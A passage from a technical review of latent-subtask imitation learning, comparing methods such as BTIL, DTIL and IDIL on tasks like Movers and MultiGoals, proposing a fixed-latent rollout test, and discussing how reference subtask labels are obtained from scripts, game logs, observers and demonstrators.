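| IQ-Learn for each member, no latent | – | −107 |

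The score of −150 in every run suggests that BTIL's agents used all 150 steps without delivering the boxes, even though BTIL correctly identified the expert's subtask about 90% of the time.

Seo and Unhelkar blame BTIL's offline training. BTIL learns only from recorded demonstrations, and it stores its policies as a table with a separate entry for every observation. Movers has about a million possible observations per member, and 50 demonstrations of roughly 100 steps cover at most about 5,000 of them. When BTIL infers subtasks, it follows an expert's path, which probably passes through many observations from its training data. But when it acts, one odd move can lead to an observation missing from that data, and its next move is then a guess as well. DTIL avoids this because its neural networks generalise between similar observations and because it also trains by acting in the task.

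The last row shows the opposite combination, a policy nearly as good as the expert's but with no subtasks. In Flood, the same latent-free method averaged 5.6 rescues, compared with the expert's 4.6. The scripted Flood team coordinated imperfectly, and Seo and Unhelkar suggest that in such simple tasks a learner can pick up one good solution from the demonstrations and ignore the others. An imitator that always followed one good plan would score well but misrepresent a team that used several.

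They also tested DTIL on two five-against-five battles from the video-game benchmark SMACv2. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning, with no scripted subtasks for the latent to match, so they simply gave every agent three latent values. DTIL earned a reward of 9.9 in the first battle, compared with 8.4 for IQ-Learn without a latent, and 8.2 against 7.8 in the second. Both won 47% of the time. The latent may have helped a little, but the differences are small and each method had only three training runs.

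### What the members cannot see

A DTIL worker's ζ receives the current observation and the previous latent value, but no earlier observations. Suppose a worker passes a teammate who is heading to belt A, then walks out of range. A person would remember the meeting and stay away from A. The model can store it only in the latent, so a value could come to mean "my teammate is probably at A" instead of "I am going to B". A model that uses the latent this way might imitate the expert better than one whose latent encodes the real subtask, as with the direction of the tour in the landmark task. But the latent has only three values for three belts, so using it to track the teammate leaves less capacity for representing destinations.

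Real team members rely on this kind of memory, and so do some simulated ones. *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) added limited visibility to Movers and Flood, and each simulated member acted on its own estimate of the full state, which could be wrong. Two members who see different parts of the same event can also end up with different partitions. One model might separate the belts while the other separates "alone" from "teammate nearby", and renumbering the labels would not make them comparable.

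Giving the learner the full state avoids this problem, but the learned models then describe each member's choices as a function of things the member may not have known. If Alice walks to the left-hand box because she hasn't noticed that Rob went right, a full-state model has to represent her choice as a response to Rob's actual position. Seo and colleagues used the full state for TIC, the coaching system in the 2023 paper, reasoning that a coach usually has a better view than the players. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, adopted because learning policies that depend on a member's whole history is still an open problem.

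Sometimes a person's actions leave their intent ambiguous even to an observer who sees everything. In *Socratic*, Seo and colleagues note that a person carrying a box is almost always heading for the truck, but a person with empty hands could be heading for any of three boxes. They ran their learned model of human players 1,000 times under each intent. The model reached the truck within 20 steps in 99.6% of the runs where that was the intent, but reached the intended box in 69% to 75%.

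### One set of roles for the whole team

One way to keep members consistent is to learn a single set of roles that they all share. Recent work on football and on teams of language models does this in different ways.

*Statistical analysis of team formation and player roles in football* (Baouan, 2025) treats the assignment of players to roles as a hidden permutation that can change from one video frame to the next, so "left back" is the same role whoever fills it. A second hidden variable records changes of formation. Ten outfield players can fill ten roles in 3,628,800 ways, so a preliminary step selects a small number of plausible permutations before the model estimates anything else. The list of roles can still come out in any order. A permutation gives every player a different role, which suits a formation but could not represent two people going for the same box.

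In *A Machine Learning Framework for Off Ball Defensive Role and Performance Evaluation*, Groom, Belo and colleagues (2026) study how teams defend corner kicks, using 14,678 corners from four Premier League seasons. They define each hidden state in advance as either "marking attacker j" or "guarding zone k". In a marking state, the defender's expected position is close to attacker j, on the side toward the goal. "Marking attacker 7" therefore means the same thing for every defender, and nobody had to label any frames. The paper describes the assignments as emerging from unsupervised learning. That is a fair description of how the model learns who marks whom, but the designers chose marking as one of the options. They also added a rule, based on discussions with coaches and analysts, that a defender never goes back from marking to a zone.

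Groom and colleagues fit a separate model to each team and each type of delivery, so zone 4 for one team may not correspond to zone 4 for another. An analyst can still match zones by location, because every zone has a centre on the pitch. Subtasks tied to places are therefore much easier to align than subtasks that differ only in purpose.

*ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) recorded the text that teams of language-model agents produced while answering questions that require several searches. It pooled the turns of all the agents and grouped them by what each turn predicted about later actions and success. It then gave the groups names such as "Researcher" and "Verifier" from a fixed list of templates. In new episodes, each of three agents received one of the roles as a written instruction. On the MuSiQue question set, these teams gave exactly the right answer 31.5% of the time, compared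 with 20.0% for teams without roles and 8.5% for teams with the learned roles shuffled. On a second question set, shuffled roles did better than no roles, 42.3% against 38.0%, so the harm from a mismatch depends on the task.

Liu and colleagues also tested consistency by moving roles between agents and changing the speaking order. The resulting actions differed 48 to 60 times as much between roles as between agents with the same role. Shared labels should produce this pattern, but all the agents ran on the same underlying model and read the same instruction for a given role, which makes agreement much easier than between two people. The original teams had no true roles to recover, so the test could assess whether the labels are usable but not whether they are correct.

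It is less clear whether movement alone can reveal roles. *Entity-Aware Sequence Transduction for Player-Centric Ball Action Spotting* (2026) describes a network that identifies which footballer did what with the ball. Its F1 score fell from 0.736 to 0.569 when the researchers removed the players' listed roles from its input. They conclude that motion cannot reliably replace this information, and suggest that limited training data may be part of the reason. A learner with more data might recover more of the role information, but DTIL had only 50 demonstrations.

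### Coaches that act on inferred subtasks

An early AI coach, described in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (2021), used prior knowledge of the task to detect over 75% of the misalignments in simulated tasks. TIC learns its models of team members from demonstrations, using BTIL with labels for 30% of the demonstrations. It inferred subtasks with over 80% accuracy in Movers and Flood and about 60% in two other tasks. These figures are averages over members, so TIC may correctly infer every member's subtask at the same time less often.

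TIC can decide when to interrupt in two ways, and per-member renumbering affects them differently. A rule-based coach consults a list of compatible subtasks written by a person, such as "both members want the same box". This fails if the members' numberings conflict. A value-based coach instead computes g(x|s), the reward it expects the team to earn from state s if the members hold the combination of latents x. It interrupts when

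max over x′ of g(x′|s) − g(x̂|s) > c + δ,

where x̂ is the inferred combination, c is the cost of an interruption and δ is a safety margin. Suppose g is 60 when Alice and Rob want the same box and 40 when they don't. With the values that *Socratic* uses in Movers, c = 1 and δ = 5, a mismatch costs 20 and justifies an interruption. Now renumber Rob's values. The entries of g move to new positions, but the inferred value for Rob moves with them, so the coach still looks up 40 and still interrupts. A value-based coach could therefore know when to speak without any labels, as long as each member's latent divides the steps correctly and the learned policies predict the reward well.

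Without grounded labels, the coach could not put its advice into words. The best combination might be "Alice 2, Rob 3", and turning that into "please both go to the left-hand box" requires knowing what Alice's 2 and Rob's 3 each mean. In TIC's experiments on Movers, the value-based coach did as well as the rule-based one or better, which suggests that the labels matter most for wording the message.

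*Socratic* applied the value-based method to people, using labels the players supplied themselves. Forty participants played Movers and Flood with a robot teammate and clicked on their destination whenever it changed, then watched a replay and corrected any mistakes. Seo and colleagues trained on 30% of these labels. They had written the robot's policy and its rule for changing intents in advance, so they only had to learn the human's model, and both members' intents had the same names from the start.

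In a randomised trial with 60 new participants, coached teams scored 90.8 in Movers, compared with 78.6 for uncoached teams, and 6.1 in Flood, compared with 5.3. The coach interrupted about four times per game in Movers and about twice in Flood. The trial is good evidence that the system helps. It is weaker evidence of how much of the benefit came from inferring intents correctly, because the uncoached teams received no advice, and a well-chosen destination might help a player even if the inferred intent was wrong. A third group, given the same number of suggestions at times unrelated to the inferred intents, would have shown how much the inference contributed.

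## Checking behaviour with task reward and with rollouts that hold the latent fixed

Papers on imitation learning usually report the learned policy's task score, which can be high even when the latent is wrong or unused. IDIL also reports the share of steps on which the model identified the expert's intent. A more direct check is to hold the latent at one value, run the low-level policy, and record where the agent goes.

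### IDIL's tasks and competitors

Seo and Unhelkar tested IDIL on the landmark task, which they call MultiGoals, with two to five landmarks. They also built OneMover, a seven-by-seven grid in which one agent carries boxes to a truck. The state gives the positions of the agent and the boxes, and the expert has four possible intents, one for each of the three boxes and one for the truck. Hand-written experts supplied 100 demonstrations of each task, half for training and half for testing. For Movers, they used 66 human demonstrations, 44 of them for training, and the learner treated the person's robot teammate as part of the environment. The remaining six tasks used simulated robots, mostly with experts that had no known intents, but the learners still received four latent values.

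IDIL competed with behavioural cloning (plain supervised copying), IQ-Learn, Option-GAIL and a variant called IDIL-J, for "joint". IDIL-J infers latents as IDIL does but refits both policies at once. It learns a single Q-function over the state, the previous latent, the action and the new latent, then adjusts π and ζ until

π(a|s,x) · ζ(x|s,x⁻) ≈ exp(Q(s,x⁻,a,x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. On MultiGoals, OneMover and Movers, each hierarchical method also had a version that received intent labels for 20% of the demonstrations.

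| Task | Expert | IQ-Learn | Option-GAIL | IDIL-J | IDIL | IDIL with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGoals-2 | 15.2 | −2.6 | −10.5 | 1.1 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| MultiGoals-3 | 22.3 | 6.1 | −11.3 | −4.6 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| MultiGoals-4 | 29.1 | −8.7 | −13.3 | −4.2 | 13.6 | 24.6 |
| MultiGoals-5 | 40.1 | −10.9 | −12.9 | 4.2 | 27.9 | 32.8 |
| OneMover | −46.8 | −45.7 | −200.0 | −91.3 | −45.5 | −46.0 |
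| Movers | −67.6 | −65.6 | −200.0 | −152.3 | −68.3 | −68.2 |

These scores are averages over three training runs. For each run, Seo and Unhelkar measured the score every 20,000 steps of practice, over eight episodes, and kept the highest measurement. Picking the best of many noisy measurements inflates the score, so a score slightly above the expert's is little evidence that the learner outperformed the expert.

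Labels did not change IDIL's score with two landmarks but raised it by 11 points with four, equivalent to about one more landmark per episode. Some of the unlabelled latents were probably poor groupings for controlling the agent, although labels also made training converge faster. Labels helped the other methods much less. With five landmarks, IDIL-J rose only from 4.2 to 6.3 and Option-GAIL from −12.9 to −12.1.

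On the six robot tasks, IDIL, IDIL-J and IQ-Learn all came close to the expert's reward. For the simulated humanoid, IDIL scored 5,370, IQ-Learn 5,350 and the expert 5,313. Using four latent values evidently did not reduce the reward there, but there were no known intents to compare them with.

### The same score with and without a latent

In OneMover, IQ-Learn and both versions of IDIL scored within half a point of each other, which is less than the variation between runs. IQ-Learn has no latent, while the labelled version of IDIL identified the expert's intent on 62% of steps, compared with about 25% for guessing. The unlabelled version's score of −45.5 is consistent with a latent that matches the expert's intents perfectly, one that the policy ignores, or anything in between. Seo and Unhelkar measured accuracy only for models trained with some labels, because the labels tie each latent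 value to an intent.

IQ-Learn can succeed in this task because the state includes the boxes. An agent that always fetches the nearest box can finish as quickly as an expert who varies the order. Seo and Unhelkar point out that a high reward therefore doesn't show that the algorithm captured the expert's intents.

| Task | Chance | Option-GAIL | IDIL-J | IDIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGoals-3 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
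| MultiGoals-5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| OneMover | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Movers | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

With labels, IDIL-J identified 64% of intents in MultiGoals-3 but scored −3.3, far below the expert's 22.3. IDIL had almost the same accuracy in OneMover, where its score matched the expert's. The comparison is rough because chance accuracy is higher in MultiGoals-3, but it agrees with BTIL's result in the team version of Movers, where the labels were accurate but the policy was useless. In these results, task score and intent accuracy did not predict each other.

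Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Options trained on reward alone often shrink to single steps, or one option takes over every episode. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure*, the researchers who first noticed this attributed it to single actions being enough to solve any such task, which leaves an agent no reward-based reason to learn longer options. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), researchers gave game-playing agents a few useful options and then added copies of them. Even four extra copies of each made no significant difference to performance. Agents given options unrelated to the task learned more slowly but eventually caught up. A final score would therefore not have revealed the duplicate or unrelated options.

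Counting how often an agent uses each latent value doesn't solve the problem either, because even use doesn't show that every value serves a purpose. In the robot-arm experiments of *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026), the algorithms that failed typically used their options more evenly than the successful ones, which favoured a few.

### Running the policy under one latent value

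The fixed-latent test checks what each value makes the agent do:

1. Choose a set of starting states, preferably from demonstrations that the learner did not train on, and use the same ones for every latent value.
2. Set x to 1 and switch off ζ, so that the latent cannot change.
3. Run π(a|s,1) from each start until the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time.
4. Record which goal it reached, or "none", by a rule written in advance, such as "within half a unit of a landmark".
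5. Repeat for the other values.

The result is a table with a row for each latent value and a column for each goal. The test needs a list of possible goals but no subtask labels. It evaluates π but not ζ, so a model can pass it and still switch subtasks at the wrong moments.

In an early version of this check, Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017, *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*) trained a simulated arm on unlabelled reaches to two or four targets, then plotted where the arm finished with the latent fixed at each value. The training objective included a term that rewarded behaviour from which a second network could predict the latent. With that term, and one latent value per target, the arm reached every target. Without it, both values led to the same target in the two-target task, and the arm reached only two of the four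 targets in the harder one. Also without the term, a walking robot trained on demonstrations of running forward, running backward and jumping jumped under all three values and never ran.

They also tried two latent values with a single target. The arm reached the target under both values, but by different routes. The values would look like duplicates in a table of goals, so the recorded paths are worth keeping too.

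For MultiGoals-3, Seo and Unhelkar drew the paths that the expert and the learned models took under each intent. They judged by eye that IDIL's paths matched the expert's intents and that the paths of IDIL-J and Option-GAIL did not. This fits the accuracies of 0.93 for IDIL, 0.64 for IDIL-J and 0.44 for Option-GAIL, but a count of the goals reached would have let readers check the judgement and see how often each model missed.

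### Reading the table of goals

Suppose a tester runs each of three latent values from 30 starting positions in the landmark task, ten near each landmark, for a total of 90 rollouts per model. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that every rollout reaches a landmark.

| Learned latent | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Starts where changing x changes the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | red 30 | blue 30 | green 30 | 30 |
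| Merged | red 30 | green 15, blue 15 | red 30 | 30 |
| Unused | red 10, green 10, blue 10 | red 10, green 10, blue 10 | red 10, green 10, blue 10 | 0 |
| Direction of tour | red 10, green 10, blue 10 | red 10, green 10, blue 10 | red 10, green 10, blue 10 | 30 |

A reader who expects the order red, green, blue will be right about only 30 of the swapped model's rollouts. Exchanging latent values 2 and 3 raises that number to 90. The swap is harmless if the reader has the table, which shows which colour each value stands for.

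In the merged model, value 2 covers two landmarks and value 3 duplicates value 1, so no one-to-one matching of values to landmarks can account for more than 45 of the 90 rollouts. In the model that doesn't use its latent, the agent goes to the nearest landmark whatever the latent's value.

The last model has the same totals as the model with the unused latent, but its latent controls every rollout. Value 1 means "go to the next landmark clockwise", value 2 means "go to the next one anticlockwise", and value 3 means "go to the nearest". Each value leads to red from some places and to green or blue from others. This is a wrong partition, which the tester can distinguish from an unused latent only by comparing rollouts that begin at the same place, as in the last column.

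Real policies choose actions partly at random, so two rollouts can end at different goals even with the same start and latent value. The tester should therefore run every combination of start and latent value at least twice. A latent has an effect if changing its value changes the final goal more often than repeating the run does.

### States the policy has never seen

Holding the latent fixed can create situations that never occurred in training. In OneMover, an expert normally heads for the truck while carrying a box. If the tester sets "go to the truck" for an agent with empty hands, the network receives a combination that was absent from training, so a strange path is weak evidence against the latent. The same problem arises when a rollout continues after the agent reaches red, because ζ would normally have changed the latent by then. Rollouts should start where a demonstrator could plausibly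 have begun that subtask and stop when the agent arrives.

The tester can also be too careful in choosing starting states. If the agent is always holding a box when the tester sets the latent to "go to the truck", it may go to the truck under any value of the latent. The most informative starts are states where the expert pursued different subtasks on different occasions, such as the middle of the landmark square.

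Some tasks have few such starts. Hausman and colleagues trained a robot gripper on grasping a block and on pushing a block it already held. These subtasks begin in different conditions, so the researchers could not plot the results as they had for the arm. Instead, they showed a series of images in which they changed the latent by hand after the grasp, and the gripper then pushed the block to its goal. A second series with the latent left unchanged would have helped show whether the gripper would have started pushing anyway.

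A latent value can also have a clear effect in one state and a different effect in another. Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, trained a simulated robot to rearrange blocks. One of their learned codes described how a skill changed the scene relative to the state in which the model had learned it, and they report that using the same code in another state "rarely reproduces the same skill". Such a code may still be useful for planning, but it doesn't have a fixed meaning such as "move the red block". They also designed a code that identifies the object and its destination, so its meaning stays the same in every state.

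Their way of recording results suits step 4 of the test. A hand-written program compared the scene before and after each execution to identify which skill, if any, the robot had performed. Neither the learned codes nor the policies trained on them used that program.

### Controls for a handful of good-looking paths

Published rollouts often start from very few places. In *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kilic, Drexel and colleagues (2026) learned skill codes by predicting where a short run of actions would take an agent, and showed rollouts of a humanoid under fixed codes from five sample states in a maze. These rollouts illustrate that the codes lead in different directions, but five starts would be weak evidence that the codes are reliable. If a latent value leads to the right goal from all five random starts, its true success rate could still be as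 low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 successes out of 30, that lower limit rises to 90%. The calculation doesn't apply if someone picked the starts because the paths looked good, which can be prevented by fixing the list of starts before running the policy.

Shuffling the latent values is a good way to check whether the policy uses them. This test runs the hierarchical policy as usual but renumbers the values passed from ζ to π, so that π receives 2 whenever ζ selects 1, and so on. Each value keeps its usual timing, and only its effect on π changes. If IDIL's score in OneMover stayed near −46, the policy would be making little use of its latent. A large drop would show that the policy depends on the latent, but a latent that encoded the direction of the tour rather than the subtask would also produce a drop.

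Robotics researchers run similar checks on policies that follow written instructions. *MESA* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, gave the strongest policy random instructions. Success fell substantially, and the policy succeeded only when it happened to attempt the right task. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) used ten tasks that share one scene. It gave each policy the instruction for a different task and recorded whether the policy completed the requested task or the original one. Recording both is better than measuring only the drop in success, because it distinguishes a policy that follows the new instruction from one that completes neither task and may only have been disrupted by the change.

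*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) counts committed approaches to a target separately from completed tasks. Doing the same would be a sensible addition to the fixed-latent test, because a clumsy policy may head for the right box every time and fail to lift it. A tester who recorded only completed pick-ups would then conclude that the latent had no meaning.

Testers should also train the learner several times, since a different starting point can change both the numbering and the groups, and keep a separate table for each run. If three runs all find the right groups but number them 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, averaging their tables would put one third of the rollouts in every cell, the same result as for an unused latent.

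Finally, people who know which subtask to expect tend to see it. If they are told that a wandering path means "go to green", they will notice that it passes near green. When the goals are places, a rule based on distance to the goal avoids this bias. Subtasks such as "tidy the worktop" need human judgement, so raters should see the clips in random order, without the latent values, and mixed with some clips from shuffled latents. They name the subtask in each clip or answer "can't tell". The tester then checks whether clips with the same latent value received the same name more often than clips from shuffled latents did.

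### Segments on display in a hierarchical latent action model

HiLAM, the system that Kim, Pinto and Kim (2026) describe in *Hierarchical Latent Action Model*, shows how far a picture of segments can go as evidence. It learns from videos without recorded actions. A pretrained network first summarises the motion between nearby frames as a vector, and HiLAM then divides the sequence of vectors into segments of varying length. At each step after the first, it computes

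pₜ = ½ (1 − qₜ₋₁ · kₜ),

where q and k are learned descriptions of the previous and current steps, each scaled to length 1. The product is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A new segment begins when pₜ is at least 0.5, so a boundary marks a point where the description changes sharply. Each segment then receives its own vector, which Kim and colleagues call a latent skill.

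The HiLAM paper's evidence that the segments are meaningful is a strip of frames with coloured, numbered segments. In segment 2 the gripper moves toward a bowl, in segment 3 it picks the bowl up, and in segment 4 it carries the bowl to its destination and puts it down. The boundaries fall near events a viewer would notice, although HiLAM was trained without labels. The strip is a reasonable illustration of what the method can do.

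HiLAM numbers each segment by adding up the boundaries so far, so "3" means "the third segment of this video" and does not identify a skill. If another recording began with the gripper already above the bowl, picking up the bowl might be segment 1. The display therefore cannot show whether HiLAM represents two pick-ups in the same way. Checking that would require comparing the segments' vectors across many videos.

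The segment boundaries are also open to question. Approaching and picking up are separate segments, but carrying and putting down share one. An annotator might well have used two segments, or four. Part of the training loss controls the average segment length, so the number of segments partly depends on a chosen setting. A fair comparison would show raters the same videos divided by HiLAM and divided into equal pieces, without telling them which was which.

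Kim and colleagues also report success rates on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. On its long tasks, a policy using HiLAM's skills succeeded 94% of the time. With a tenth of the demonstrations, it reached 45%, compared with 23% for BAKU, a policy without a hierarchy. These gains came largely from pretraining on video. BAKU reached 91% when it received the same kind of pretraining on human videos, with motion vectors and no skills, while the hierarchical policy without pretraining reached 67%. The learned skills may account for the difference between 91% and 94%, which is weak evidence that they correspond to meaningful subtasks.

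LIBERO's starting positions add to the uncertainty, because in six of the ten tasks in its object suite, the target object is in the same place in every standard start. When Ide and colleagues moved targets by 4 to 12 centimetres, one policy's success rate fell from 98% to 22%, and another's fell from 98% to 90%. They did not test HiLAM, but a policy clearly can do well on these tasks by learning the target's usual position instead of identifying the object.

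The fixed-latent test could separate these possibilities for HiLAM, even though its skills are vectors instead of numbers. A tester would take the vector from a "pick up the bowl" segment, hold it fixed in the low-level policy, and run the robot in scenes where the bowl has moved. If the gripper goes to the bowl's new position, the vector is related to the object. If it closes where the bowl used to be, the vector encodes a location. Running vectors from other segments from the same starts would show whether the gripper goes for the bowl regardless of the vector.

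## What counts as the demonstrator's real subtasks

Running a policy with its latent fixed at 2 can show that this value sends the agent to the green landmark, but not that the demonstrator was going there at the steps labelled 2. Showing that requires reference labels from outside the learner, which researchers have taken from the expert's own program, game logs, human observers and the demonstrators themselves.

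### Experts with a script

The most reliable subtask labels come from a programmed expert. In Multi-Jobs, the conveyor-belt task, each worker's program stores the belt the worker is heading for and uses that value to choose its movements. Seo and Unhelkar wrote by hand the rules for when a worker changes belts. The labels are exact, and anyone could test them by changing the stored value and seeing whether the worker changes direction.

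Even exact labels can be an odd standard for judging a learner. While a worker waits for its teammate to leave belt B, the script labels those steps "belt B". A viewer would probably call this waiting, and a learner that sensibly gave waiting its own value would lose accuracy. Another problem is that, as Seo and Unhelkar describe the rule, the random choice that follows a meeting could be repeated at every step while the two workers are in view. The stored target might then change several times in a few steps, too fast for a learner to infer from noisy movements.

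Scripted experts also match the learner's model unusually closely. Like the model, each one chooses from a short list of targets and switches between them using a rule based on its current observation. High accuracy on these experts carries over to people only to the extent that people plan this way.

### Labels computed from a game log

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* tested its method, HiSD, on 500 recorded episodes of Minecraft. The player was VPT, a network that OpenAI had pretrained on videos of the game, and each episode ended when VPT had collected two blocks of stone. A program then labelled the frames using changes in VPT's inventory and a record of the blocks VPT had hit or broken. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* calls these labels "algorithmic annotations derived from domain knowledge", not universal truths.

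A log records what happened but is poor evidence of why. The labels include mining a dandelion, a peony and a rose bush, none of which helps a player get stone, which takes wood, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. VPT probably broke the flowers while wandering or aiming at something else, but the log would look the same if breaking them had been its goal. Walking raises the opposite problem, because one label can cover different subtasks. Going to a tree and going to a rock serve different goals, yet the skills shown in the paper include a single "Walk". In the landmark task, each subtask is to walk to a particular destination.

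The researchers labelled the same recordings with two sets of skills, a finer set of 44 and a broader set of 14. The broader set has one skill for logs from any of six kinds of tree, another for grass, ferns and flowers, and another for granite, gravel and clay. With one pairing of learned and reference labels for the whole dataset, HiSD's F1 was 18% on the 44 skills and 53% on the 14.

The choice of reference labels can change the score for the same latent values. Suppose half the logs are oak and half are birch, and one latent value covers chopping both. Each value can match only one reference label, so half of the chopping counts as wrong if oak and birch have separate labels, but all of it counts as right if they share one.

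The reference doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because HiSD also received the number of skills as an input. It could form up to 44 groups in one test and up to 14 in the other, and its output changed too. OMPN (Ordered Memory Policy Network), an older method in the same experiments, provides a cleaner comparison. The average depth, size and branching of its hierarchies were identical to two decimal places in both tests, which suggests that it found the same segments each time. Its F1 still rose from 7% to 15%, so changing the reference alone was apparently enough to double the score.

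Neither set of labels is wrong. Any wood will make a pickaxe, so the broader set is probably closer to VPT's subtasks in this task. For a player who wants a dark oak floor, the wood species would be part of the subtask.

### People who watch

Researchers usually judge the labels on a recording by how closely the annotators agree. Psychologists have studied how people divide activity into parts by asking viewers to press a key whenever one meaningful unit ends and another begins. According to *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* (2022), earlier studies found that people press at very similar places. To measure agreement in the 2022 study, the researchers correlated each viewer's presses with the share of all viewers who pressed in each second of the film. They then rescaled the correlation to allow for how many boundaries each viewer marked, so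 viewers who divide the film at different levels of detail can both score well.

The level of detail at which viewers divide an activity depends heavily on the instructions. In *IBES*, a study of a tool for writing instructions, viewers of one film marked an average of 4.6 units when asked for coarse ones and 12.0 when asked for fine ones. For a second film, the averages were 6.1 and 18.1. Practice requirements can also influence the level, though less obviously. In *Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity* (2023), viewers had to repeat a practice film until they marked at least three units.

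Coarse and fine boundaries tend to line up in time, as *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* (2024) notes, so fine units may subdivide coarse ones. The same study found that a separate group of raters judged boundaries to be stronger when more viewers had marked them. Boundaries therefore vary in strength, and a yes-or-no reference requires a cutoff. *The Hippocampal Film Editor* (2018) kept boundaries that at least two of 16 viewers had marked. *How does it end?* (2024) kept only the moments at which agreement passed a 99% threshold for chance, which left an average of 6.13 coarse boundaries per video.

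These experiments vary how often a new unit begins, whereas the two Minecraft label sets differ mainly in how many kinds of activity they name separately. A learner can match a reference in one of these respects but not the other, as LOVE did in the task of picking up objects.

A more basic problem with using agreement as evidence is that annotators can agree on a plan the demonstrator didn't have. Two annotators who see a player walk toward the near box may both write "near box" when the player meant to go past it.

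### Asking the demonstrator

Players know where they mean to go, so researchers can ask them. For their 2022 paper, Seo and Unhelkar had 33 people play Movers and Cleanup with a robot teammate. Every five steps, and whenever a box or bag changed state, the program disabled the controls and prompted the player for their destination. Players could also report a change at any time. They could pick up or drop things only at the destination they had marked, which gave them a reason to keep their reports up to date.

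In Movers, players were asked the question 14.9 times in an average game of 68.1 steps. Every step in the dataset has a label, so most labels must repeat the player's last report. If a player changed course between questions, a few labels could be wrong. A player who was waiting to see which way the robot went still had to name a destination. Being asked every five steps may also lead people to make plans they otherwise wouldn't. The clicks and replays in *Socratic* interrupt players less but rely more on their memory.

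*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) measured how well such reports fit behaviour. The analysis covered 806 people, each of whom learned one of 30 networks of eight places by travelling around it. The researchers then described ten trips and asked which place the person would set as a subgoal. On average, one person's choices correlated at 0.71 with the overall choices on the same network. The correlation was 0.63 when people were asked which place they would visit along the way, and 0.37 when they were asked where they would like to be able to teleport.

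For some of the trips, the person had already taken one of several equally short routes. That route passed through the reported subgoal 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The difference is statistically clear but small. Correa and colleagues asked about subgoals minutes after the trips so that the question couldn't influence the route, and they note that the delay probably weakened the link between route and reported subgoal. They had also told people during the trips that setting subgoals might help, so the study is weak evidence that people set them unprompted.

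### Do people plan in parts?

These reports can be right only if people do plan in parts. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) began by asking which division of a set of tasks would help a planner most. They imagine an agent that has not yet settled any of its choices, and calculate what share of the possible combinations of choices would solve every task. Each choice that requires the one right move out of three divides that share by three. A subtask such as "go to the doorway" can raise the share, because its choices need settling only once for all the tasks that use the door. But each added subtask also lowers the share by giving the agent another option to choose from. The best division is the one with the largest share. It also gives the shortest description of the solutions, an idea close to LOVE's.

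They then tested whether people find these divisions. Forty people learned a town of ten places by memorising each place's three neighbours, without seeing a map, and then chose a site for a bus stop. After adjustment for chance, their first choice was one of the two places joining the halves of the town 4.4 times as often as one of the other eight. However, a bus stop there is useful even to someone who never breaks a plan into parts. The bus-stop question also resembles Correa and colleagues' teleportation question, whose answers correlated at only 0.58 with the subgoals people named directly.

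The Tower of Hanoi experiment is more informative. In this puzzle, the player moves discs between pegs without placing one on a smaller disc. Solway and colleagues used a problem with two solutions of equal length, one of which crossed fewer boundaries between the regions in their best division of the problem. Of 35 people, 17 mostly took that solution, seven mostly took the other, and the rest apparently favoured neither. The number of moves can't explain the preference, so the way people divided the problem may well have influenced what they did, though plainly not in every case.

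Correa and colleagues have a different theory, in which people choose subgoals to save planning effort. The value of heading from s to a subgoal z is

R(s,z) = −(expected length of the path + expected time spent planning it).

A person walking to the post office may benefit from going through a familiar café because the route from there is easy to work out. If subgoals help by making planning easier, the best ones depend on how a person plans. In one of the paper's examples, a subgoal halfway along the route reduces the work for two systematic search methods but increases it for a random walk. Two people who plan differently could therefore have different subtasks in the same task.

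This theory, combined with one of the systematic searches, predicted people's answers better than Solway and colleagues' theory and the one in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (2020), which groups closely connected places. A simple count of how often a place lies on the shortest routes predicted the answers even better. People's subgoals seem fairly predictable, but no theory is reliable enough to replace the demonstrator as the source of reference labels.

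### Experts that nobody gave subtasks

Some experts, such as the trained network that played the StarCraft battles in SMACv2, have no script and cannot be asked about their subtasks. Seo and Unhelkar chose three latent values for those battles only to see whether a latent variable would help.

The robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics program, are a similar case. Seo and Unhelkar gave the learner's latent variable four possible values because Jing and colleagues had done so. In Seo and Unhelkar's table of tasks, only AntPush, in which a four-legged robot has to push a block aside, is marked "Maybe" under intent. Even on AntPush, IQ-Learn matched the expert's score without a latent variable.

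A latent could still correspond to something in these recordings. For the one-legged Hopper, it might mark pushing off, flying and landing, which would fit the three values that Option-GAIL settled on. In a battle, it might separate advancing from retreating. A researcher could check such labels for accuracy, for example by comparing the Hopper's with the moments when its foot touches the ground. But the labels describe movement, and calling them the expert's subtasks assumes that the network organised its behaviour that way.

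That assumption can be tested. *Learning to Decompose* (2025) reports that neural networks that learn to travel through graphs develop subgoal preferences like people's, so a network may have subgoals that nobody programmed. Someone could adapt the approach of Kobayashi and colleagues by looking for a signal in the StarCraft network that persists throughout a retreat, altering it, and seeing whether the unit turns back. Without such a result, there is no expert subtask to score the three values against.

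### Facts about a plan or descriptions for a purpose

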